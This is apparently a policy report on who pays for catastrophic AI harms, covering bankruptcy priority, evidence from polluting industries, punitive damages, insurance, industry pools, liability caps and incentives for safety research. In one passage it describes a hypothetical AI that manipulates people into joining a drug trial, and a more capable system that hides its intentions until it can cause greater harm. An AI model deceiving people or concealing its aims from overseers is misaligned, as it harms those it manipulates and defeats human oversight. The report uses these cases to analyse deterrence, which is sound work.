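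Secured creditors, which are lenders with a claim on particular assets such as a data centre's chips, are paid first in bankruptcy, according to IEEFA, an energy-finance research institute. A developer with $30 billion in assets would pass the test above. If it borrowed $15 billion against those assets and paid the money to its shareholders, only $15 billion would be left for victims, and it would fail the test.

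In principle, a company could pledge everything it owns to lenders and leave accident victims with nothing. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, explains why this is difficult for American polluters. A lender that takes over a contaminated site may become liable for cleaning it up. Texas can also collect some clean-up costs at oil and gas wells from a bankrupt producer before its secured lenders are paid.

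Congress could put victims of an AI catastrophe ahead of secured lenders in bankruptcy. Lenders would then have a reason to ask about safety before financing a developer. They would probably also charge even careful developers more for loans, because few banks can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Victims may also struggle to collect damages from frontier AI companies, which rent most of their computers, because they can't seize chips that belong to Microsoft or Amazon. The most valuable remaining asset might be the model's weights, but it would be reckless to auction a model that had just caused a catastrophe. Friedman worries that a failed developer's staff and assets could go to less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors.

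Subsidiaries make the problem worse. In the earlier example, a $100 billion company moved its risky work into a subsidiary with $50 million. If the courts could not reach the parent, the $10 million precaution would save the subsidiary only $25,000 a year in expected damages. A check on ability to pay should therefore look at the assets of the company that victims could sue, minus secured debt, rather than at the group's published accounts.

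### Evidence from other industries

Much of the evidence on whether companies behave this way comes from polluting industries, where the damage often exceeds what a small firm owns.

Some diseases, such as cancers caused by substances at work, take years to appear. A company can hand the dangerous task to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this idea with a statistical analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

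This is suggestive, but Boomhower points out that such studies compare industries that may differ in other ways. For instance, new workplace-safety rules arrived in the same years and may have affected dangerous sectors more than others. The findings also apply only partly to AI. A frontier developer can't easily hand its largest training runs to a small firm, because the runs cost more than $100 million and the developer wants to keep control of the weights. It could more easily contract out hazardous tests or the operation of agents. Many AI harms also come to light faster than a cancer does, so the small firm has less time to disappear.

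Texas provided a much better test. Oil and gas producers there are supposed to plug their wells when production ends, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Some went out of business and left the state to do it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond, a sum the state can claim if the producer leaves environmental damage behind. Boomhower reports that the bonds ranged from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for more than 100. Nearly all producers bought theirs from an insurer. A safe producer typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, while a risky one could pay more than 10% to 15%.

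Producers had to comply when their annual licences came up for renewal, on dates they could not choose. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these staggered dates to separate the effect of the bonds from changes in the oil price and other events. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Smaller producers that remained cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

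Safety improved as well. According to Boomhower, departing producers abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the number of violations by large drillers did not meaningfully change, as the theory predicts for companies that could already pay.

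The safety results are less certain than the results on firms leaving the industry, because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked the other rules that the state's oil regulator changed in 2001 and 2002 and found none that seemed likely to explain the improvement. When Louisiana was used as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller but still large, at 51%.

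The bonds had these effects even though they covered only a small part of the possible cost. Plugging an abandoned well cost Texas $55,629 on average in 2026, according to IEEFA, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells would cover less than half the cost of plugging one. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells still had no established owner. The bonds seem to have worked mainly by making it expensive for risky producers to stay in business, and to have been much less effective at funding repairs.

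This evidence applies best to small AI developers and deployers, such as the companies that sell legal advice, and much less to Anthropic or Google. Texas also had thousands of producers and frequent accidents, so insurers could learn which producers were risky. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a 1998 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about who pays to clean up toxic sites. Before the ruling, courts in some parts of the country held a parent company liable if it controlled its subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited liability to parents that directly operated the polluting facility. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in areas where parents gained protection with plants in areas that already had the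 narrower rule.

Plants whose parents gained protection from liability released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution onto or into the ground over the next five years. Akey and Appel had data on nearly 7,000 parent companies and compared plants with the same parent, so differences between careful and careless companies are unlikely to explain the result. The plants did not produce noticeably more goods, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes in their production processes to reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as one would expect if the judgment-proof problem was the cause.

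Akey and Appel's results matter for drafting an AI liability law because they suggest that companies spend less on safety under the narrow rule of parent liability in *Bestfoods* than under a broader one. The ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophic harm, is close to the narrow rule because it applies to a parent only if the parent has day-to-day managerial authority over the work. The definition of an affiliate in California's SB 53 is closer to the broader rule that the Supreme Court rejected.

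The size of the effect may not carry over to AI developers. Plants pollute every year, so researchers can measure a 5% increase. If an AI developer became 5% less careful about a rare catastrophe, nobody could tell from the accident record. The Strategic Management Society describes a related study in which one extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies with dirtier operations may choose to have more layers.

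Companies can also become judgment-proof over time. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American firms that had permits to release pollutants into public waterways and went bankrupt. They exceeded their permitted limits 50% more often as bankruptcy approached, then returned to their earlier rate after filing. Because the study covers only firms that went bankrupt, it can't show how often struggling companies in general behave this way. Still, the finding is a reason to check a developer's finances every quarter rather than only when it applies for a licence. A developer that depends on its next round of investment could run short of money quickly, and it might cut safety work well before it missed a payment.

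### Losses that no company could pay

No developer has enough assets to pay $16 trillion. Insurance and industry pools can increase the amount available, but not to that level. Weil would instead have courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident of the same kind, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to recruit volunteers, manipulates people into taking part. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted it to deceive anyone. Some of the volunteers suffer terrible side effects, and a court can compensate them. But a more capable system with the same fault might behave well until it had a chance to do something far worse. Weil calls such a case a near miss and would make the defendant pay for that larger danger too.

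Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Its developer has $100 billion and can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay only $10 million a year for catastrophes. Near misses are 1,000 times as likely, with a 10% chance each year. If a court added $9.9 billion in punitive damages to each one, the developer would expect to pay another $990 million a year. It would then count the full $1 billion when deciding how careful to be.

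If there were only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss would be 0.1% a year. The court would have to award $990 billion after each one, and the developer could not pay that much. Even if the developer lost all of its $100 billion after every near miss, its expected liability would be only about $110 million a year instead of $1 billion. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme disasters if near misses are that rare.

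Estimating the risk would be very hard. The $9.9 billion award is based on one near miss in 1,000 becoming a catastrophe. If the court thought it was one in 100, the award would be almost $100 billion, which would bankrupt the developer. Overestimates and underestimates might balance out over hundreds of cases, but there may be only a handful.

Experts disagree widely even about the overall danger from AI. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. A jury would have to make a similar judgment about a single incident, after hearing from experts chosen by each side. Weil recognises this difficulty and wants safety researchers to prioritise better methods for such estimates.

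The US Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has held that due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court expected few awards of ten or more times the compensation to be acceptable. If the people in the drug trial had lost $10 million, an extra $9.9 billion would be 990 times their compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court allowed juries to consider the harm a defendant might have done to the claimant, but not to punish the defendant directly for harm to other people, who would be almost everyone at risk in a catastrophe. A legislature could try to avoid these limits with a fine payable to the state, but developers would probably challenge it as excessive.

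Such large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. A legislature might send most of the money to a public fund, so that a few victims of one drug trial would not collect $9.9 billion. But victims who had lost $10 million and could keep little of the award would probably accept $100 million to drop the case. The developer would then pay about 1% of what the court would have ordered, and nobody else would learn about the danger. Requiring a judge or the attorney general to approve these settlements would help, but only if somebody had reported the incident.

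The most serious objection to punitive damages is that a catastrophe might come without warning. A system that hid its intentions until it could do great damage, as in Weil's example, would not cause smaller accidents first. Punitive damages might still influence a developer that expected near misses, but they would do little to reduce dangers that gave no warning.

Where no company could pay and warnings are unlikely, the law must rely on something other than money. Shavell mentions prison, which can deter executives whose company has nothing left to lose, although it is costly to impose. It would also be hard to justify for someone who had taken every precaution known at the time. Weil suggests considering requiring government approval before a developer releases a model, as with new medicines. Approval would not depend on the developer's assets, but the agency would need enough engineers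 and compute to find dangers the developer had missed.

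## Insurance, industry pools and caps

A legislature can require developers to arrange funding for a disaster before one happens. It might make them prove that they hold enough money, buy insurance, or fund an insurer of their own. It could also make competitors cover one another's losses, or cap what the industry owes and leave the rest to the state.

The start-up in the earlier example has $5 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. It skips a $10 million precaution that would halve the chance, because the precaution would save it only $2.5 million in expected damages. A good arrangement would lead the start-up to take the precaution as well as pay the victims.

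### Proof of ability to pay

A financial responsibility requirement, such as the Texas rule on oil and gas wells, makes a company prove it could pay a set sum. The company can usually show its own assets, buy a bond or buy insurance. It bears the cost in each case, but its choice affects who has a reason to monitor its safety. If it relies on its own assets, a regulator checks its accounts, but nobody checks its models. The seller of a bond pays the victims and then tries to recover the money from the company, so it mainly wants to know whether the company will stay solvent. An insurer usually can't recover its payments from its client, so it loses money whenever the client has an accident.

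The right sum is hard to choose. If it were $1 billion, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would meet the requirement by showing their accounts, and would have no new reason to be careful. If it were $50 billion, the start-up would need another $45 billion of cover, and nobody sells that much.

### What insurers sell today

In October 2025 Dey reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the company's potential losses.

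Anthropic had a similar shortfall. In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of using their work without permission to train its models. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was paying for settlements partly with its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement. Anthropic could afford it because it was about 1% of the cash and short-term investments the company reported a year later, but the same bill would have bankrupted most start-ups.

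Anthropic's share-listing documents also warn that individual insurers, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, but the policies insurers sell support this warning.

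Ordinary business insurance may be shrinking too. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The other two each remove part of this cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because a complaint mentioned AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

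More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April 2026. In July, ISO's parent company, Verisk, was drafting another exclusion for AI agents. But insurers may decide not to use the exclusions they have permission for. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. A Verisk vice-president told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the wording. By November the exclusions were still spreading and most businesses had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

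These exclusions mostly affect deployers, but they also matter to developers because a victim who can't collect from an uninsured deployer has more reason to sue the company that trained the model.

CSIS may be too pessimistic about this market. Its sponsor, Fathom, promotes one of the remedies it recommends, licensed private bodies that verify AI products. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

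The specialist market for AI insurance is small. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false outputs, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million. Munich Re, a much larger insurer, agrees on a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the model falls below it. A $50 million policy would cover one thousandth of the start-up's possible loss.

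Insurers are cautious partly because one model can fail for all its users at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost certainly pay between 70 and 130 of them, so it can set a premium with confidence. If every customer uses the same model and any failure affects them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average payout is $100 million in both cases, but the insurer would need $10 billion available to sell the second set of policies safely.

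Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, judging by airlines and nuclear operators that hold several large policies. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is 1.5% of that. He also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures, which are among the AI disasters people fear most.

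### When insurance makes companies safer

If insurance were compulsory, developers would pay the premiums and pass some of the cost on to customers, and insurers would monitor the developers. But a law that requires developers to buy insurance does not require anyone to sell it. If legislators demanded $1 billion of cover now, they might put start-ups out of business.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because they have less reason to prevent losses they no longer bear. This problem is known as moral hazard. If the start-up bought full cover for a $5 billion loss at a fixed premium, it would gain nothing financially by preventing that loss.

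An insurer can counter this by charging less for safer behaviour. Suppose an insurer covered the start-up for $15 billion and could see whether it had taken the $10 million precaution. The precaution would cut the insurer's expected payments by $7.5 million a year, so the insurer could lower the premium by that much. The start-up's own expected damages would fall by another $2.5 million, so its total savings would equal the cost of the precaution. With a $50 million policy, the premium would fall by only $25,000 a year, and the start-up would still skip the precaution.

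Insurers have a mixed record at reducing harm. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. Cyber insurers did much worse, according to the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They competed on price rather than on how well clients protected themselves, and by reimbursing ransoms they may have helped finance the attackers. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information, which lowered clients' liability but made further harm more likely.

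Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer's efforts more than make up for the moral hazard that insurance creates. The table applies his main conditions to frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Probably met, because developers are racing and competitors can copy safety research without paying |
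| Clients are few and large, so it is worth inspecting each one | Met |
| One accident would cost the insurer so much that it can't wait for claims data | Not met while cover is small and excludes most catastrophes |
| Liability is clear, strict and stable | Not met in the United States |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, or its clients own it | Partly met: a few small specialists, but no insurer that developers own jointly |
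| The insurer can recognise and price the danger | Mostly not met, because data are scarce and some models have restricted access |

Insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence. Under negligence, victims must prove carelessness, so an insurer can save money by helping its client look careful, for example with checklists or a policy of not writing things down. Under strict liability, such tactics are less useful, and preventing the accident is often the best way to avoid paying for it.

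Trout would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine claims, preferably through one specialist insurer that they own together. A single insurer could keep the benefits of its safety research instead of sharing them with competitors. But if it misjudged a danger, there would be no other insurer to disagree, so a government tester should review its methods. Trout works for the insurer AIUC, which did not fund the paper.

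### A developer's own insurer

A captive is an insurer that a company sets up to cover its own risks. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s, and OpenAI has discussed creating one. The developer's shareholders provide the money, so unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers, nobody independent has a financial reason to monitor the developer.

Victims could benefit from a captive even if it is only "a balance sheet partition", as CSIS dismissively calls it. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims owed $50 billion collected only about $22 billion, because suppliers also had claims on the company's $120 billion in cash. Suppose the company had put $20 billion of that cash into a captive that could pay only accident victims. They would get that $20 billion plus about $12 billion from the remaining cash, or about $32 billion in total.

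The captive adds no new money, however, and it fails if it lends most of its cash back to the developer. Trout would not let developers satisfy an insurance requirement with a captive that covers only its parent. A reasonable compromise would be to count a captive towards compensation if it holds safe assets outside the developer's control, and to require separate outside cover so that somebody inspects the developer's work.

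### How the nuclear industry shares the cost

The best-known industry pool covers American nuclear power stations. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear accidents on terms that electricity companies could afford. The act combines insurance, an industry pool and a cap on liability.

Each large nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the amount required since January 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor's operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whether or not it was involved in the accident. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, these contributions provide roughly $15 billion, bringing the total to about $15.5 billion.

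Above that limit, operators owe nothing. The act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims but sets aside no money for them. In 2016 Japan's government expected compensation for the Fukushima accident to cost ¥7.9 trillion, about $70 billion at the time, or more than four times the American limit.

Victims might also wait more than six years for the full amount of the second layer, because operators pay it only after an accident and no reactor can owe more than about $25 million a year. The insurance layer is faster. Trout notes that insurers are part of the government's emergency plan and are ready to send staff and immediate financial relief.

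Insurers inspect nuclear plants for safety and adjust premiums based on what they find. Operators have reviewed one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, a power that no federal office has over AI models in general.

### A pool of frontier developers

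Friedman proposes a similar scheme for AI, called "shared residual liability". If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the other developers would have to cover the remainder. He bases the scheme on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

Suppose six developers join a pool. Each carries $500 million of insurance and can owe up to $5 billion for a catastrophe that another member causes. The member that caused it must first use up its own money. If the start-up caused the $50 billion loss, its insurer would pay $0.5 billion and the six developers would pay $5 billion each. The total would be $30.5 billion, leaving $19.5 billion uncovered.

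The table shows how the result depends on which developer is responsible, assuming victims have first claim on that developer's money. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Source of money | Start-up with $5 billion | Developer with $25 billion | Developer with $120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The responsible developer | 5 | 25 | 49.5 |
| The five other developers | 25 | 24.5 | 0 |
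| Uncovered | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |

A pool therefore helps most when a small or medium-sized developer causes the disaster. It would give the start-up's victims more than five times the $5.5 billion they would otherwise have received. They would still get only 61 cents on the dollar if nobody covered the rest.

A legislature could make the other five cover everything by raising each one's maximum to $8.9 billion. Or it could require that death and injury claims be paid first and let businesses bear the shortfall, since many of them have insurance or can absorb a loss. Taxpayers could pay the remainder, perhaps through a public compensation fund. Whatever combination the legislature chooses, the statute should set the order of payment before anyone knows who the victims are.

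The pool could also fail when victims need it. A catastrophe might frighten investors away from every AI company, and some members might be unable to pay their $5 billion. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this, but $30 billion would sit in safe investments, perhaps for decades, and a small developer would have to contribute everything it had. A legislature could collect part of each contribution in advance and require a bank guarantee for the rest.

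Friedman warns that making a developer use up all its money before the pool's other members contribute might bankrupt it and halt valuable safety work. He suggests alternatives, such as starting the pool's payments at a fixed sum and making the responsible developer repay the others over time. But a court can keep a bankrupt company operating under new owners, so sparing its shareholders seems unnecessary.

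### Would developers police one another?

Friedman expects the pool's members to watch each other because each could lose money through another's mistake. They might agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. A tool that is hard to sell but reduces everyone's risk would become worth developing. Friedman would add an exemption from competition law to make sure this cooperation was legal.

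The start-up's precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points a year, which is worth $2.5 million to each developer that could lose $5 billion. The six together would save $15 million, so it makes sense for them to fund the $10 million precaution jointly. But each would prefer the others to pay, and if two refused, the remaining four would spend exactly as much as they saved. The pool therefore needs the power to require precautions as a condition of membership.

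In 1975, Congress made reactor operators share the cost of one another's accidents, but as Trout points out, the operators did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The smaller amounts at stake may explain part of the delay, since each reactor's share was then at most $5 million, while a developer in this pool could lose $5 billion. Still, it would be risky to assume that AI developers will police themselves before their first disaster.

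AI developers may also find it harder than electricity companies do to police one another. American power stations mostly serve separate areas, so one operator loses little by showing another how it runs a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a rival's safety inspector could learn valuable secrets or call for a delay for commercial reasons. This would be less of a problem if inspectors worked for a jointly owned insurer and were barred from passing information to its members.

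A pool that charged every member the same premium would make careful developers subsidise careless ones. Suppose members pay premiums in advance and the pool covers $25 billion of any catastrophe. Five careful members each have a 0.04% chance of causing one in a given year, and a careless sixth has a 0.16% chance. The pool's expected annual cost is $10 million for each careful member and $40 million for the careless one. An equal premium would be $15 million a year, so each careful member would pay $5 million too much and the careless one would pay $25 million too little.

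Friedman wants each developer's contribution to reflect its risk, and suggests a formula based on compute, parameter count and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size better than how careful it is. A developer that took the $10 million precaution would pay the same as before, and one that delayed a dangerous model might pay less only because its sales fell. Inspectors' ratings would give developers a better incentive to be careful, though members would argue about them.

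Shared liability also depends on the underlying law holding somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If victims must prove negligence and usually fail, the pool will rarely pay and its members will have little reason to watch one another.

### Who benefits from a cap?

Contracts already cap much of what developers owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS, and other developers offer comparable terms. A hospital that paid OpenAI $200,000 over those twelve months could recover at most $200,000 under the contract, even if a faulty model cost it $20 million. Several developers make an exception for copyright claims against their customers, which they promise to cover. Only a statute can cap claims by people who have no contract with the developer.

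Supporters of a statutory cap argue that insurers and investors need to know the most they could lose. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, and victims may do better if a developer accepts a cap in return for strict liability and a guaranteed pool. Under that arrangement, the start-up's victims would get $30.5 billion instead of $5.5 billion.

It would be a bad bargain if the developer had $120 billion. Without a cap, that developer could pay for the whole loss, and the $10 million precaution would save it $25 million a year. A $5 billion cap on its own payments would cut that saving to $2.5 million, so the developer would skip the precaution, as the start-up does. The victims would also be $19.5 billion worse off. A cap on what developers owe for each other's accidents is therefore much easier to defend than a cap on what they owe for their own.

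Opponents call liability caps a hidden subsidy because someone else bears the loss above the limit. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, and $30.5 billion of cover, the uncovered $19.5 billion has an expected cost of $19.5 million a year. If taxpayers guarantee that part without charge, the developer gets free insurance and can undercut a competitor whose safer product doesn't need the guarantee.

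Such a subsidy is hard to estimate even for nuclear power. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Estimates for AI would probably vary even more. In the example, if the yearly chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the subsidy would be $195 million.

The state could charge developers for the guarantee, as Trout has proposed for disasters that private insurers can't cover. Even an inaccurate fee would make the subsidy smaller and easier to see. If legislators want to subsidise AI for its wider benefits, they should approve a stated amount of public money rather than hide the subsidy in a liability limit.

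CSIS proposes preparing a federal guarantee to cover losses beyond what private insurance and an industry pool would pay. It cites a July 2026 report by AIUC, other insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which outlines about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS argues that if the optimists are right about the insurance market, the guarantee would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free guarantee benefits developers even in years without a disaster, because it saves them the premium.

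The subsidy may persist even if a government refuses to create a guarantee. If the government considers a developer essential to national security, it may rescue the company after a disaster whatever the law provides, and the developer may count on this. A published guarantee for which the developer pays a fee could be better than an unspoken, free one. It should compensate victims but not protect the developer's shareholders from losing their investment.

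A law with a pool or guarantee must also define the event that triggers payment. This is harder for AI than for nuclear accidents, which happen at a known site, because a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of companies at once. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and they settled only in January 2024. If one faulty model update cost 100,000 businesses $200,000 each, the total would be $20 billion, but each loss might look like an ordinary software failure. The statute should name an official who can treat such losses as a single catastrophe, and it should set a deadline for that decision.

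## Paying for safety research, and deciding who does it

The start-up in the earlier example could halve the risk of a catastrophe with a $10 million precaution, but somebody had to invent that precaution first. Many dangers have no such precaution yet. For example, researchers still have no dependable way to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well afterwards. Liability can help pay for the research needed to develop these precautions only indirectly, by making it profitable for developers to learn how to avoid accidents.

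### What liability leads developers to study

Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million a year in damages. A $10 million research project has an even chance of finding a way to cut that by $24 million a year. The expected saving is $12 million in the first year alone, so the developer should fund the project.

Strict liability rewards research more reliably than negligence does, for the same reason that it leads developers to take hidden precautions. Under negligence, a developer might even lose by inventing a better precaution, because courts could start to expect it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a mixed rule in *Liability for robots II*. Careless operators and victims would bear the cost of accidents they cause, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which nobody was careless. In theory, manufacturers would then profit from research that makes robots safer.

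Even strict liability gives a developer a reason to fund research only when the research lowers its own damages. Suppose a $50 million project would save each of six developers $12 million. The total saving would be $72 million, but no developer would spend $50 million to save $12 million. They could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. Patents help if the result is a device, but a general finding, such as a better way to detect deception, is hard to patent and easy to copy. If one developer keeps its discovery secret, the other five developers' models stay as dangerous as before.

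### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Research can also increase what a developer pays. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $20 million of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and a repair that prevents $16 million of the harm costs $5 million. Without the test, the expected harm is $4 million. With the test, the expected total for testing, repair and remaining harm is $2.8 million, so society is better off if the developer runs it.

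Testing may leave the developer worse off. If victims can prove their whole case with the test results but recover only a quarter of their losses without them, a developer that tests expects to pay the full $2.8 million, compared with $1 million if it never tests.

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to avoid looking for dangers may be stronger for AI than for other dangerous products. Regulators can demand tests and reports from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, so those companies can't as easily remain ignorant of the dangers of their products. A developer that finds a danger also creates evidence that it knew about it, which can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation.

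He doubts that strict liability would solve this, because victims must still prove that a particular model contributed to their injury. In his example, a criminal downloads a model whose weights the developer has published and uses it in a cyberattack. The victims may never find out which model it was, whereas a model run on the developer's own servers can leave logs. Publishing the weights may therefore reduce the developer's risk of being held liable, even though it is the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, a jury could at least treat the decision to publish as careless.

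Meta's recent trials show why company lawyers fear internal research. More than a decade ago Meta, then called Facebook, hired social scientists to study how its service affected users. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for enabling the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and the trial evidence included internal documents, according to The Next Web (2026). A Los Angeles jury also found against the company that week. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, concludes that internal researchers' work can become a liability.

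Whistleblowers had already alleged that Meta was acting on this lesson. They claimed that its legal staff altered, blocked and shut down research on teenagers' safety and used attorney-client privilege to conceal it, according to a 2025 letter from US senators (published by Senator Blackburn's office as *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*). Meta replied that there was nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers (quoted in a 2025 Senate Judiciary Committee document).

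Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, points out that AI developers lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades, so they have reason to take the verdicts seriously. But the verdicts don't prove that developers are better off not studying harms. A former Facebook executive who testified in both trials told Vanian that the research seemed to contradict the company's public statements. The juries would have had less reason to be angry at a company that had published the same findings or acted on them.

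Statistical evidence from medicine also links public information about harm to lawsuits. The US Food and Drug Administration usually publishes reports of injuries involving medical devices, but between 1999 and 2019 it also kept an undisclosed collection of reports for 100 categories of device. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) uses this difference to show that whether reports are public substantially affects the likelihood of litigation. A developer that reports its incidents openly could therefore expect more lawsuits than a secretive competitor.

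### Making ignorance more expensive

A legislature could triple the damages owed by developers that had not tested. In the example, skipping the test would then cost $3 million on average, more than the $2.8 million for running it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages of this kind for developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or employ independent investigators. Directors and officers of a company that had employed no such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe.

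He doubts that any of this would be enough without compulsory outside checks. His support for them is a change from 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He explains that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged then.

Another option is to limit how claimants can use what a developer finds. In American damages suits over air crashes, claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' opinions about what went wrong while leaving logs and test results available to victims. It would make engineers more willing to write frankly, but it would not help the developer in the example, whose problem is the test results.

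### Evidence from other industries

Studies of liability and innovation mostly measure patents, new products or total research spending, and very few examine safety research separately. They are still useful for judging the common claim that liability stifles innovation.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs with research spending at large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the sample average, liability costs raised research and development intensity by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative.

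The 15% is a correlation, and part of it may arise because companies that invent more attract more lawsuits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) accepts that causality is hard to sort out, and reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales. He also reads the results more pessimistically than most people who cite them, emphasising that very high liability costs discourage new products.

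*Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a simple model to explain why both effects can occur. A company's gain from replacing its current technology is the extra profit plus the expected savings on injuries, which equal the reduction in the chance of an injury multiplied by what an injury would cost the company. Suppose a company could develop a safer product that earns no extra profit but cuts the chance of an injury by two percentage points. It could also develop a more useful product that earns $6 million more but raises that chance by two points. The table shows how much the company would gain from each, before research costs.

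| Cost to the company of an injury | Gain from the safer product | Gain from the more useful but riskier product |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | A loss of $4 million |

Higher liability shifts research towards the safer product and may stop work on the riskier one. Whether society benefits depends on what it loses if the riskier product disappears.

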